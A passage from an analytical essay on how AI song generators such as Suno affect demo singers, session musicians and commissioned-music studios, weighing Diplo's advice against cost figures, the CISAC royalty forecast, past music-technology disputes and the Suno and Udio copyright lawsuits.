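The Verge reports that writers used to pay a "track guy", a producer who makes the whole recording, $500 to $1,000 for a professional demo. Reaves now pays $96 a year for Suno. For a writer who needs 50 demos a year, the costs are:

- Hired, low end: 50 × $500 = $25,000
- Hired, high end: 50 × $1,000 = $50,000
- Suno: $96, or $1.92 a demo

A writer who would otherwise have paid for all 50 demos saves between $24,904 and $49,904, and the subscription costs less than a fifth of the price of a $500 demo. Reaves writes about 200 songs a year, which would cost $100,000 to demo at $500 each, and she used to save up for the demos she could afford. If a writer paid for ten demos a year before Suno and now makes 50 with it, musicians have lost $5,000 to $10,000 in fees, because the other 40 demos would never have been made.

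The track guy loses most of this money. He may play nearly everything himself and hire a singer only when he needs one, and The Verge doesn't say how he divides the fee. If a singer usually gets $150 of it, losing fifty demos would cost her $7,500, a serious loss for someone who makes a living from small jobs. Ian Fitchuk, who produced Kacey Musgraves' *Golden Hour*, remembers "a whole world" of musicians who made six figures from demo sessions alone.

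AI probably isn't the only cause of the decline in demo work. Kenny Greenberg, a guitarist who has worked in Nashville since the 1970s, said that publishers offer fewer deals than they used to and no longer pay for a band to record demos (Lefsetz, 2026, *Suno Demos*). Anderson likewise called AI "the final nail in the coffin" for demo studios, which suggests they were already in trouble. Some of the demos now made with Suno may therefore be ones that publishers had already stopped funding. Suno also makes publishers much less likely to ever restore those budgets.

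### Singers who say the software sang it better

Several singers have agreed with Diplo about AI vocals, though they had less reason to want him to be right. Christy described a singer who heard an AI demo and said, "I hate this robot. She's singing it better than I am." The country star Joe Nichols recorded "Say La V" after its writers pitched it to him with a Suno demo. He called Suno's singers "the best singers in the world combined as one singer" and said nobody could do anything as good, according to Saving Country Music's *Joe Nichols Reveals How Nashville Is Using New AI Tools*.

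The most detailed account is a songwriter's essay, RealClearBooks' *A.I. Panic Hits Music City* (2026). The writer uploaded a rough demo and lyrics to Suno and asked for a "dark, soulful indie country cover". The results varied wildly, and one version had a singer who sounded ready for the radio but a hideous drum sound in the second verse. After many attempts, the writer got two good versions and combined them. The AI voice had control and a backcountry drawl that the writer, a good singer from Florida, could not match.

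These singers' testimony is somewhat better evidence for Diplo's first claim than his own, because people usually overrate their own work and a singer gains nothing by admitting that a $15 subscription produces better vocals. But like Diplo, they knew which voice was AI, and the essayist was judging the best of many generated takes.

They didn't respond as his advice would suggest, though. Nichols uses Suno to hear how a song might sound in another style, but sang the released version himself. The essayist muted the AI singer, recorded a new vocal over the generated band, and thought that hearing the AI arrangement first had improved the vocal. In both cases the singer whose name was on the song chose to sing it, a decision that a singer working for hire doesn't get to make.

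Others regret that they or their colleagues used the software. The Nashville Scene's *Making Room for Home Studios* reports that the producer A.B. Eastwood was halfway through writing a song when his co-producer suggested running it through Suno to hear it as 1990s R&B. Eastwood tried to accept the idea, but said "it felt like cheating" because they hadn't yet tried to solve the problem themselves. The producer Jacob Durrett, who otherwise admires Suno, told The Verge that he hates it when the program produces a voice exactly like a friend's. He says this has happened many times, and the friend presumably gets no fee.

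### Commissioned music and the Singapore studios

Musicians who make music for advertisements, television and games may be more exposed than demo players, since their clients rarely need a particular performer. Some music and voiceover firms in Singapore say their project budgets have fallen by up to 60%, according to CNA's *Singapore music studios feel the squeeze as clients turn to AI-generated content* (2026). A studio whose budgets fell by that much would need two and a half times as many projects to bring in the same money:

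1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5

"Up to 60%" describes the worst-hit firms, and the typical fall could be much smaller. Still, some independent evidence suggests that AI is part of the cause. CNA's *As generative AI ads flood Singapore market* (2026) reports that agencies in Singapore specializing in AI content said in August that demand had risen sharply over six months. At least some clients are moving their money from other suppliers to these agencies.

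Clients may also have less to spend. In Adobe research covered by Marketing-Interactive's *Is Gen AI the solution to SG firms making marketing dollar cuts?*, 28% of organizations in Singapore had cut their marketing and customer experience budgets and 35% planned to do so within a year. These figures don't measure how deep the cuts were, and the cuts may have come too early to explain what studios saw in 2026. The two explanations overlap, because a client with less money has a stronger reason to try AI.

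A third possibility is that the studios use AI themselves and charge less. If a studio replaces a $600 singer with software and passes on the saving, its budget falls by $600, its profit stays the same, and the singer bears the whole loss. To separate these causes, a studio could compare its prices for jingles, which a client can now generate, with its prices for work that still needs people present, such as recording a concert. If both fell equally, AI would be a poor explanation.

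Musicians elsewhere describe a similar decline. The composer Leo Sidran said in July 2025 that work for him and his peers had dropped sharply since late 2024 (Malay Mail, 2025). He suspected that former clients were using AI, but he didn't know. Michelle Lewis, a songwriter who also works in children's animation, told Rolling Stone that overall "no one's working". According to Whiting's *'I can't be friends with the machine'* (2025), game studios already short of money have been tempted to use AI instead of voice actors, many of whom work on contract without steady employment.

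Many hip-hop producers now generate imitation soul records with AI and sample those instead of licensing real ones from the 1960s and 70s or paying studio musicians to play something similar. Young Guru, Jay-Z's longtime engineer, estimates that more than half of sample-based hip-hop is made this way. He hasn't published a count, but he is well placed to notice the trend.

### A survey of producers and engineers

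Sonarworks, which makes audio software, surveyed more than 1,100 producers, engineers and songwriters. Seven in ten said they try AI tools at least occasionally, and one in five said they use them regularly, The Decoder reports. A software company's survey probably attracts people who like software, so regular use may be lower among musicians as a whole.

Most respondents use AI for specific chores, such as cleaning up old audio, separating a recording into its parts, and mastering (the final adjustment of a track before release). Very few of these uses resemble replacing a singer, but Eastwood named mastering engineers among the colleagues he already sees losing money to AI. A producer who adapts by using AI to master his own tracks may therefore be taking another musician's job.

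The published findings cover how people use AI, not whether they have lost work, and they don't separate session singers from everyone else. Testing Diplo's advice would require asking musicians in each role how many paid sessions they had this year and last year, then comparing those who use AI with those who don't. That comparison would need care, because successful musicians have less need to use AI.

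### The forecast of a 24% loss

The most widely repeated forecast comes from CISAC, the international confederation of societies that collect royalties for songwriters and composers. In *Global economic study shows human creators' future at risk from generative AI* (2024), it calculated that 24% of music creators' revenues will be at risk by 2028. CISAC puts the 2028 loss at €4 billion, and SOCAN Magazine gives a total of €10 billion over five years if regulation doesn't change. A loss that starts at zero in 2024 and grows by €1 billion a year would produce both figures.

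The consultancy PMP Strategy made the calculation for CISAC. It divided royalties into types, such as streaming, and projected from past growth what each would bring in by 2028 if generative AI didn't exist. It then estimated how much of each type AI music would take:

loss = sum of (royalties without AI × share taken by AI)

The shares are the least certain part of the estimate. PMP Strategy interviewed people in the industry, held workshops with the collecting societies and turned their judgments into percentages. It had to rely on judgment because there were few actual losses to measure in 2024, but people worried about AI could easily have settled on shares that were too high.

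The 24% is also a loss compared with the imaginary world without AI, which is easy to miss. If €4 billion is 24% of the total, creators would have collected about €16.7 billion in 2028 without AI:

- Without AI: €4 billion ÷ 0.24 ≈ €16.7 billion
- With AI: €16.7 billion − €4 billion ≈ €12.7 billion

Music creators collected €12.59 billion in 2024, up 7.2% on the year before, according to Music Week's *CISAC*. The forecast therefore implies that they will earn about the same in 2028 as in 2024, before adjusting for inflation. That would be a bad result for a growing business, but much less severe than losing a quarter of today's income.

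Creators' worldwide royalty collections rose by about 11% to a record in the latest figures, according to *CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen* (Schlinger, 2026). Part of the rise came from a one-off boost from the MLC, the American organization that collects some streaming royalties for songwriters, and the total includes other arts. If music collections grew at the same rate, they reached about €14 billion and would have to fall by about 9% to match the forecast for 2028.

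The forecast looks most doubtful for streaming, where CISAC expects AI to account for a fifth of income by 2028. Even if AI's share of plays is at the top of Deezer's range, 3%, it would have to grow almost sevenfold in about two years. PMP Strategy thought streaming services might fill mood playlists with AI tracks to save on royalties. Deezer has done the opposite, though another service could decide the savings are worth the complaints. CISAC's other forecast, that AI will make up 60% of music libraries, seems more plausible. These libraries supply stock music for small television productions, a market Rolling Stone describes as practically "toast".

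CISAC writes that it commissioned the study to show "the enormous value that copyright works bring" to AI companies. In its *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI* (2024), the consultancy PMP Strategy declines to guarantee its conclusions. This disclaimer is common, but it is worth remembering when people quote the figure as fact. Lili McGrady, who co-founded a Nashville company that certifies songs as human-made, called 24% "a conservative estimate".

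UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, gave the same figure of 24% by 2028 in a February report covering more than 120 countries, according to UN News' *Artists face steep income decline due to AI, UNESCO finds* (2026). UNESCO probably took the figure from CISAC, since the match is too exact to be a coincidence. If so, the two reports provide only one independent estimate.

The forecast is nearly irrelevant to session singers because it covers royalties that pass through collecting societies, not session fees. PMP Strategy also excluded voice cloning, reasoning that it mostly concerns performers' rights, and counted only music that AI makes from start to finish. Under that rule, a song is human-made if a Nashville writer demos it with Suno and a star then records it. The forecast therefore leaves out the demo singer's lost fee, though it does cover the royalties of the songwriter, who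 saved money by using Suno.

### Who gains by adapting

Lewis said songwriters like the software because it lets them work alone, keep the whole copyright and save the cost of a producer. All three advantages come from needing fewer people, so producers aren't automatically safe, since a track guy is a producer too. Diplo's security comes less from knowing how to use AI than from his name, his contacts and his ownership of the records he makes.

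Telisha "Nikki" Jones, a Mississippi poet who had not been working as a singer, received one of the largest rewards from AI music. She uses Suno to turn her words into R&B songs by an artificial singer called Xania Monet. She signed a multimillion-dollar record deal in the fall of 2025, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026). Jack Tempchin, who wrote "Peaceful Easy Feeling", sang his new songs into Suno and released the results as an album. AI gave both writers a singer and a band. A singer who already has a good voice and earns her living performing for writers like these gains much less from the same program.

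Some musicians have kept work by recreating what AI produces. When Kenny Chesney wanted to record a song and copy the exact sound of one instrument on its demo, Greenberg told him that Suno had generated the demo and the instrument didn't exist. Greenberg offered to approximate it with a blend of guitar and keyboard. In Ohio, the therapist and dating coach Chrishonna Greene generated a theme song for her podcast with AI, then had the Akron composer Eriq Troi remake it in the studio, WYSU (2026) reported. Greene worried that the AI platform would own the original, and she might have used that free version if she had been sure of her rights.

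Other people have refused to adapt and are still working. Anderson doesn't use AI, Fitchuk has avoided Suno, and Jon Sherwood, who co-wrote a hit for Bailey Zimmerman and Luke Combs, still writes without it. Diplo's "must" is therefore wrong if taken literally. But all three are established, and a beginner competing for the same publisher's attention has less freedom to refuse AI.

The RealClearBooks essayist described that competition at a pitch meeting in Nashville, where a publisher's scout listened to fifty songs and kept perhaps half a dozen. Several had Suno's polish. If polished demos win, every writer has to make them, so Diplo is partly right that people have to adapt. But the scout will still keep only about six songs, so the writers as a group gain nothing except lower costs, and the demo musicians lose their fees. The polish didn't always help. Everybody admired the first AI recording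 until they noticed that the song was bad, and a man in the audience said he had recognized Suno in about ten seconds.

A demo singer could use Suno to produce whole demos and sell them, picking the best takes by ear. Suppose this lets her finish ten demos in the time she used to spend on one. If writers order no more demos than before, she can fill her week only by taking the work of nine other singers. Even if writers order ten times as many, the price will drop toward what it costs them to make demos themselves, which is $96 a year plus their time. The first singer in town to offer this might do well, but it can't work for all of them.

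### Licensing a voice

A singer could also license her voice to an AI company and be paid each time somebody generates a song with it. This would be a much better answer to the problem Diplo describes, since she would earn money from the software that replaces her. But it is hard to find a session singer who has reported making a living this way so far, and the licensing deals musicians discuss mostly involve recordings rather than individual voices.

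The Singapore start-up Wubble makes one-time payments for recordings to train its model, Fortune (2026) reported. For example, it might ask a studio in Buenos Aires for ten hours of Latin music. Co-founder Anand Roy says Wubble pays better rates than streaming services do. But streaming rates are low, and a single payment can be a poor trade for a musician who then loses regular work to the model.

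Suppose a company pays a singer $5,000 for a day or two of recording, and the resulting model leads her to lose 25 demos a year at $150 each. The payment covers 16 months of her losses, which come to $3,750 a year. She may still be right to accept. If she refuses, the company will pay a different singer, the model will work almost as well, and she will lose the demos without getting the $5,000. Each singer has a reason to sell cheaply even when all of them would be better off holding out, which is one argument for bargaining through a union. A star is in a stronger position because nobody else can supply the voice her fans want.

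Larger deals with record companies may not help musicians much. *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes the paper's argument that these fees go to whoever holds the rights, often a publisher or label and not the person who made the work. WNXP expected the same of deals with Suno and Udio, and was interested in a new Nashville platform called Soundbreak because it has songwriters behind it. Songwriters tend to hold some rights in their songs, but a singer who took a flat fee for a demo in 2015 may have nothing to license, even if a model was trained on her voice.

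### Driving instead

Diplo's alternative to adapting is to drive for Uber. Drivers choose their own hours, which suits people who perform at night, but they earn less than their fares because they pay for the car, fuel and repairs. If a singer clears $15 an hour after those costs, she would have to drive 500 hours to replace the $7,500 from 50 demos, or nearly ten hours a week for a year.

Many musicians already have other sources of income. The essayist's fellow hopefuls at the pitch meeting included fathers with regular jobs and retired veterans, and none of them had left music. A singer who loses her demo work will probably spend fewer days singing for pay and more doing other work, a change that counts of people who quit music may miss.

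A singer who became an Uber driver would need a car and would again be doing a job that software can do. Diplo expects driverless taxis to replace Uber drivers eventually, and Waymo's were already carrying paying passengers in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles before he wrote the post. Even a modest fleet can hurt drivers by taking some of the best-paid trips in a city.

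## How earlier disputes over music technology ended

Diplo's third claim is that technology always wins and resistance to it ages badly. In four well-known disputes, the technology that musicians or record companies opposed mostly spread. But in three of them, the opponents also won payment or established that others needed permission.

| Dispute | Did the technology spread? | Did musicians lose work? | Did resistance change the terms? |
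|---|---|---|---|
| American recording ban, 1942–44 | Yes | Yes, especially in theaters and radio | Yes, record companies paid for live concerts |
| British motion against synthesizers, 1982 | Yes | Some did, but there is no good count | Hardly |
| Unlicensed sampling, from 1991 | Yes, with licenses | Some may have, but licensing also created work | Yes, producers had to get permission and usually pay |
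| Napster, 1999–2001 | The service closed, but digital listening spread | Income from recordings fell sharply | Yes, later services needed licenses |

### The recording ban of 1942

Sound films cost thousands of American theater musicians their jobs around 1930, and radio stations and jukeboxes began playing records where bands used to perform. By 1935, James Petrillo, a union leader in Chicago, had been fighting this for years. That year the city's branch of the American Federation of Musicians got local broadcasters to agree to destroy each record after playing it once, according to *Timeline of Labor Issues in the U.S. Music Industry*, which cites James Kraft's history *Stage to Studio*.

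*Buried Under the Fecundity of His Own Creations* (2004) describes musicians' argument that the government could not control recording technology. Their union, however, did control its members' labor. Petrillo became its national president in 1940 and stopped members from making records on August 1, 1942. The ban lasted until November 11, 1944, according to University of Maryland Libraries' *The Recording Ban of 1942*.

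The record companies had stockpiled recordings, so they could wait at first. In February 1943, the union offered to return to work if the companies paid it a fixed royalty, which it would distribute to unemployed musicians. Local 802 AFM's *The silence was deafening* calls this a novel approach because the union was asking employers to share responsibility for unemployment caused by technology. The companies refused to finance a fund that the union alone would control, and asked the National War Labor Board to order the musicians back to work.

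Decca gave in first, in September 1943, and agreed to pay 2.5% of its annual gross sales. Its two biggest rivals, Victor and Columbia, held out for another 14 months, which gave Decca a virtual monopoly on new pop records, according to DownBeat (2024). In October 1944, Petrillo rejected an appeal from President Roosevelt to end the strike, and the two companies then accepted Decca's terms. The royalties came to $4.5 million by 1947, according to the Music Performance Trust Fund, which implies record sales of about $180 million:

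$4.5 million ÷ 0.025 = $180 million

The fund paid musicians to play free concerts across the United States and Canada. The American Federation of Musicians says it became the largest employer of live musicians in the world. But Local 802 AFM's *Another take on James Petrillo* (2016) says most of the money went to part-timers who earned their living outside music, and that many members in big cities believed Petrillo was using it to get re-elected.

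*The Petrillo complications* (Seth's Blog, 2026) also objects that the royalty didn't go to the musicians who played on the records. This is a weaker criticism, because the union had asked for the royalty for musicians whom records had put out of work, and studio players still had jobs. But part-timers with another profession probably hadn't lost much to records either.

The first fund turned out to be illegal, and the union needed a second ban in 1948 to secure a replacement. An independent trustee runs the new fund, and Sony, Universal and Warner still pay royalties into it, according to the Music Performance Trust Fund's *Our Mission*. AFM Local 655's *A Brief History of the Music Performance Fund* reports that the fund sponsored 11,000 performances and paid musicians $10 million in 2004. That is about $909 a performance, or $180 each for a band of five, which is decent pay for an evening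 but doesn't replace a steady job in a radio orchestra.

The ban also did some damage. Nobody recorded the beginnings of bebop, which Charlie Parker and Dizzy Gillespie were developing at the time. Singers weren't in the union, so they could keep recording, and according to Seth's Blog, this created an opportunity for Frank Sinatra and started the big bands' decline. The bands had other problems during the war, but Petrillo didn't intend the ban to help their singers replace them.

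Session singers striking against Suno would find it hard to repeat his success. Record companies needed new performances once their stockpiled recordings ran down, but a song generator that has already been trained can keep producing vocals however long singers refuse to work.

### The 1982 motion against synthesizers

Barry Manilow toured Britain in early 1982 using synthesizers for parts an orchestra might have played. That May, the Central London branch of the Musicians' Union passed a motion to ban synthesizers, drum machines and other electronic devices that could imitate conventional instruments. Its members feared losing work in studios, theaters and concert halls.

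The union never adopted the ban nationally. It would have been hard to enforce, and it would have stopped synthesizer players, who were musicians too, from working in order to protect other musicians. The branch was also late, since the Human League's "Don't You Want Me", an almost entirely electronic record, had been the British No. 1 the previous Christmas.

Of the four cases, this one best supports Diplo's advice. The technology spread, and people now mostly remember the motion as a joke. But the fear behind it was reasonable, because a producer could replace a string section with a good synthesizer and a drummer with a drum machine. Nobody has a reliable count of the lost sessions, partly because cheaper production also let people make records they couldn't have afforded with a full band.

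Some players did adapt. The New York session drummer Jimmy Bralower became a sought-after drum machine programmer, using what he knew about how a drummer would play a part. That is close to what Diplo recommends. It worked for Bralower because somebody had to program every beat on the early machines, and producers would pay a specialist to do it. A song generator can produce a vocal with much less human help, so there may be less of this work for singers.

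Unlike Petrillo, who let the companies keep making records and charged them for it, the London branch tried to keep the machines out. It had nothing to offer a producer who already owned one.

### Sampling after 1991

Hip-hop producers of the 1980s built tracks from pieces of other people's records, often without asking. Owners of the originals objected that this was theft. In December 1991 a federal judge in New York agreed with them, in a case about Biz Markie's use of Gilbert O'Sullivan's "Alone Again (Naturally)". The ruling opened with "Thou shalt not steal" and stopped sales of the rapper's album. He called his next one *All Samples Cleared!*

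Sampling survived, but it became more expensive. In *Creative License* (2011), Kembrew McLeod and Peter DiCola calculated that Public Enemy's *Fear of a Black Planet*, a dense collage of samples, would have lost money on every copy if the group had paid later license rates. Resistance to sampling changed who got paid, and it also changed how records sounded, because producers had a strong reason to use one or two recordings instead of dozens.

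Musicians didn't always get paid when others sampled their playing. Clyde Stubblefield played the drum break on James Brown's "Funky Drummer", one of the most sampled recordings, but he didn't own the rights and received very little from its reuse.

The new rules also created some work. Producers hired musicians to replay old parts, which avoided paying the owner of the original recording, though they still needed permission for the composition. Others made new recordings for people to sample. *The Kingsway Basic License* (2021) describes how a producer called Frank had trouble clearing samples for important collaborations early in his career. He started making his own recordings in the style of the 1970s records he loved, shared them with friends and eventually sold them in packs for about $40. Other producers now sell packs through his site.

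### Napster and the technologies that lost

Napster, which launched in 1999, let people copy songs from one another's computers for free. Record companies sued it that December. Metallica sued in April 2000, and its drummer, Lars Ulrich, delivered a list of more than 300,000 users whom the band accused of sharing its songs. Many fans never forgave him. But the courts sided with the record companies, and Napster shut down its network in July 2001.

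If Diplo meant Ulrich as an example of someone who fought technology and lost, he was only half right. Other file-sharing services replaced Napster, and American revenue from recorded music fell from about $14.6 billion in 1999 to less than $7 billion in 2014. Economists disagree about how much of the decline file sharing caused. Felix Oberholzer-Gee and Koleman Strumpf (2007) found an effect on album sales statistically indistinguishable from zero, while many other researchers found substantial losses.

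Ulrich was unpopular with the public, but he was right that services should get permission to distribute music. Streaming services are about as convenient as Napster was, but they license the music and pay for what people play. Many musicians think they pay too little, but that complaint is about the terms, not whether services should pay at all. Diplo talks about winning as if a technology and the company selling it were the same thing, but Napster went bankrupt even though digital listening prevailed.

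Technology doesn't win "every time", either. Digital audio tape, a cassette format introduced in 1987, made near-perfect copies, and record companies threatened to sue over it. In 1992 Congress required digital recorders for home use to limit repeated copying and charged their makers a royalty. The format was useful in studios, but few households bought a recorder, because of high prices as well as the record companies' opposition. People easily forget such cases because they no longer use the technology.

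### "Espresso" and the people who make loops

Diplo's example is Sabrina Carpenter's "Espresso", which he told Wall was "like two Splice loops". He is nearly right about the beat. MusicRadar's *Everyone can make this tune* traces the guitar part and the drum loop to one sample pack by the producer Oliver, with the drums slowed from 105 to 104 beats a minute. A third sample, a drum fill, also appears to come from Splice. In *Splice CEO Kakul Srivastava on where to draw hard lines around AI*, Patel says most of the song is in a sample pack.

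That isn't true of the finished record. The bassline isn't a loop, MusicRadar found no loop behind the synthesizer parts, and Carpenter sang the vocal. Producer Julian Bunetta told Music Week's *Hitmakers* that he found the guitar loop, changed the chords and made the bassline. He, Carpenter, Amy Allen and Steph Jones then came up with the song in about 20 minutes.

The 20 minutes fit Diplo's theory that customers want music made quickly, but Bunetta and the others spent another three or four hours on the song that day. He and Carpenter kept adjusting her voice, the sections and the effects, including the amount of reverb on a woodblock, from the summer of 2023 until just before its release in April 2024. By the time Music Week published Bunetta's account, "Espresso" had more than 1.5 billion streams on Spotify. Anyone with a Splice subscription could have used the same loops, so the loops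 alone can't explain its success.

Loops also come from people who agreed to supply them. Splice's *Terms of Use* (2014), last updated in September 2025, says the company engages musicians, vocalists and producers to make its sounds. Customers get a permanent license to use a sound in new recordings, but they don't own the sound and may not train AI on it.

The deal still isn't generous to loop makers. Customers owe no royalties on a record that uses a loop, and Splice tells them they don't have to credit the loop's maker. Patel guessed that whoever made the "Espresso" loops earned no extra money from the hit, and Srivastava agreed that this was the downside of being royalty-free. Oliver doesn't sound bitter. In Splice's *Oliver talks production tips, the “Espresso” sample, ’00s hip hop, and more*, he says he is "always so blown away" by what people make with his sounds, though he was speaking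 on the company's own site.

Srivastava told Patel that a few makers earn hundreds of thousands of dollars. Splice's *You've paid $25 million to musicians* cites the singer KARRA, who was working at a sandwich shop when she released her first pack of vocals and later got a publishing deal. The company chose these success stories, and most makers presumably earn far less. But KARRA's career is a useful comparison for a session singer, because she adapted to a new technology by recording vocals for it.

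Splice has since added AI tools. One of them, Variations, generates new versions of a sound in the customer's key and tempo, and Splice says the original maker gets paid again when somebody uses one. The AI Musicpreneur points out that the company hasn't addressed whether the makers consented. Even if she is paid, a singer might still object to software altering her performance.

Some listeners felt cheated when they learned about the loops in "Espresso", but there was no strike or major lawsuit, so the song is a weak test of whether resistance fails. Splice's business benefited in part from an earlier group's successful resistance. Companies already sold discs of sounds for sampling before 1991, but loops that came with permission became much more valuable once using a record without permission could get an album withdrawn.

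### Drum machines, Auto-Tune and Dr. Dre

Dr. Dre made the same historical argument in a New York Times interview published on August 23, 2026. He said he had told opponents of AI that they sounded like someone who would have been "against the drum machine when it came out", or against synthesizers. He also said that only people who "have trouble creating" see AI as a threat, according to MusicRadar's *Dr Dre has words for those who oppose the use of AI*. The rapper Tyga prefers Auto-Tune, the pitch-correction software, and says AI is "no different" from it.

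The comparison fits Dre's own use of AI fairly well. He says he uses it "to see what it would do with what I just did" (Waworuntu, 2026, *Dr. Dre says he’s “embracing” AI in music production in latest interview*). He has already made something and wants another idea about it. He is also right that critics often mistake a new sound for the end of music. Drum machines helped create hip-hop, and Cher's "Believe" and T-Pain's records turned Auto-Tune into an effect people wanted to hear.

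He is wrong about who feels threatened, because musicians who have no trouble creating can still lose work. A drummer who lost sessions in 1982 might have been one of them, and so is a demo singer whose clients now use Suno.

Saving Country Music's *No, AI Is Not “Just Like AutoTune”* replies to Tyga that Auto-Tune still needs a human to sing, while Suno needs only existing recordings, which it uses without permission. According to the article, Auto-Tune also never won complete acceptance, since Jay-Z attacked it in a 2009 song and people still accuse singers of hiding behind it. The rap producer DJ Quik made a related objection to AI after Dr. Dre's interview. "You can't recreate somebody that's still here doing what they do," he said, according to Okayplayer's *Dr. Dre’s Stance on A.I. Draws Criticism*.

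The point about needing a singer is strong against Diplo, who says he no longer needs one, but weaker against Tyga, who used AI for guitar solos and not for singing. AI changed Tyga's vocals less than Auto-Tune would have, though it may have taken work from a guitarist.

The point about recordings is mostly right too, but some older machines also used them. The Linn LM-1, a drum machine from 1980, played back real drums that a Los Angeles session drummer had recorded for it. His work therefore helped a machine take jobs from many other musicians. But he knew what he was recording for, and the machine contained only his drum hits. Somebody still had to decide where every beat went, whereas a song generator can generate the melody and phrasing as well.

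In that respect, generated vocals are more like the records Petrillo fought than like a synthesizer. A record also gave a radio station a complete performance without a musician in the building. The musicians on those records had at least agreed to make them and been paid, but the union still persuaded the record companies to pay for the jobs that other musicians lost.

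## What lawsuits, copyright and contracts mean for generated vocals

The lawsuits against Suno and Udio test Diplo's third claim, that resistance to music technology always fails. No American court has yet decided whether it was legal for the companies to train on recordings without permission, but since 2024 their opponents have won licenses, settlement money and a judgment in Germany. The law is also relevant to his first claim, that a producer no longer needs anybody to sing, because a producer who generates vocals doesn't get some of the rights he would get by hiring a singer.

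### The fair-use question

Universal, Sony and Warner sued both companies on June 24, 2024, for copying their recordings to use as training data. They alleged that the output could closely resemble the originals. In one of their examples, a request for 1950s rock and roll with an "energetic male vocalist" produced 29 outputs that evoked Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode". The American Federation of Musicians' *First Amended Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2026) repeats this example.

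In October 2026, Suno again admitted taking training audio from YouTube, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). Its main defense is fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the original's market.

The market factor is probably the hardest to predict. Suno can argue that competition from new songs has always been legal. The record companies reply that generated songs can dilute the market for existing recordings even if no generated song copies one. In 2025 two federal judges in California disagreed about this argument in cases over books. Vince Chhabria thought it could often defeat a fair-use defense, though the authors suing Meta hadn't proved it. William Alsup rejected it, comparing it to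 a complaint about schools teaching children to write well.

Deezer's figures make dilution harder to prove, since its users play few fully AI-generated tracks. The record companies may do better to argue that they lost license fees, because some AI companies now pay for training data. Suno can answer that this argument is circular, because it would owe no fee if training were fair use.

The record companies also accuse both services of "stream ripping", which means getting around YouTube's technical barriers to download recordings. A company could win on fair use and still be liable for how it obtained the music. Udio argued that YouTube's system only prevents copying, while the relevant law covers barriers to access, but Judge Alvin Hellerstein let the claim continue in April, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid* (2026). In August,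 Judge F. Dennis Saylor allowed a similar claim against Suno. Neither judge has decided whether the companies broke the law.

### How much Suno could owe

The first case against Suno covers 560 recordings. On September 18, Universal and Sony filed another over 60,202 more, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). American law allows up to $150,000 for each work if the infringement was willful, so the maximums are:

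- First case: 560 × $150,000 = $84 million
- Second case: 60,202 × $150,000 ≈ $9.03 billion

Suno could pay the first amount, but the second is well above its $5.4 billion valuation. The real figure would probably be much lower. The second case would cost about $45 million at the usual legal minimum of $750 a work, or about $181 million at $3,000 a work, which is roughly what the AI company Anthropic paid per book in a settlement with authors. This wide range gives Suno a good reason to settle even if it expects to win.

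Suno has asked Saylor to pause the second case until he rules on fair use in the first. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that the deadline for motions asking him to decide the first case without a trial is June 22, 2027. It may therefore be some time before an American court tests Diplo's prediction that the opponents will lose.

Sony is the only major record company still suing Udio. After a judge refused to let Sony add more than 30,000 recordings to its case, the company filed another suit in July. On December 1, a judge gave Udio until December 18 to hand over a sample of its prompt and output logs, according to Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026). The two sides hired a neutral statistician to help choose a representative sample. Such a sample could show how often users ask for something close to an existing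 record, and it is better evidence than examples picked by either side's lawyers.

Settlements with the major companies won't necessarily help musicians who own their recordings. The country singer Tony Justice and other independent artists have brought a proposed class action against Suno. Judge Saylor let their copyright and stream-ripping claims continue but dismissed their claim under Tennessee consumer law, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno, Inc* (2026).

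### The judgment in Munich

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and publishers, has won the clearest victory over Suno so far. On July 31, 2026, the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in its favor over six compositions, including "Forever Young" and "Daddy Cool". When GEMA entered each song's original lyrics, its title and a musical style, with no instructions about the tune, versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno's model produced recognizable melodies.

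The court concluded that the models had memorized the songs. It held Suno, not the users, responsible for the results because such simple prompts didn't control the music. SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026) reports that GEMA used between four and 176 prompts for each song. Four is few enough to worry Suno, but a producer is much less likely to reproduce by accident a song that took 176 prompts, especially if he types in his own lyrics.

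The judges also applied American law to the training, which took place in the United States, and found that all four fair-use factors counted against Suno. They relied heavily on how closely the outputs resembled the songs. A judge in Boston doesn't have to follow them, and most Suno songs don't reproduce a famous tune. But the ruling suggests that a company can't necessarily avoid European courts by training elsewhere. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* describes the ruling as the first in Europe to find that training done entirely outside the EU can still create liability under German copyright law.

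The court has not yet set the damages, and the judgment isn't final. GEMA also won a case against OpenAI over song lyrics in November 2025, and OpenAI has appealed. The Danish society Koda sued Suno the same month. All three cases concern songwriters' rights, so a session singer whose voice was used to train the model would get nothing directly from them.

### What the record companies licensed

Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with Udio and Suno in November. Music Business Worldwide's *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings* reports that Merlin, which licenses music for independent labels, made a deal with Udio in January 2026 and the publisher Kobalt followed in April.

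Udio turned off downloads after its deal with Universal while it prepared a licensed service. That makes it less likely that Diplo was using Udio when he spoke to Wall, since he would have had trouble exporting a vocal for a record. In the new service, reportedly called Starstruck, users choose an artist and a recording and make a cover, remix or other variation. The rights holders reportedly own the results, which makes the service a poor substitute for a session singer.

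Warner's deal left Suno more useful to producers. Suno agreed to replace its old models with licensed ones and to limit downloads on most plans, though not in Suno Studio. Warner's artists can choose whether to let Suno use their names, voices and songs. Boisvert (2026) reported in *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* that Suno was training on licensed music by September 2026. Universal and Sony argue that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music too, according to Campbell (2026) in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*.

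So far, opponents have made the companies pay for some of the music they use and restrict some of their products, but they have not stopped generated vocals. This resembles the compromise over sampling more than the total defeat Diplo predicts.

### Whether performers get paid

When Universal settled with Udio, it said its artists would share in the settlement and the new licenses, according to Bloomberg Law's *Universal Music Settles Lawsuit With AI Startup Udio* (2025). In such announcements, "artists" usually means the stars named on the records and excludes the players and singers who took a flat fee.

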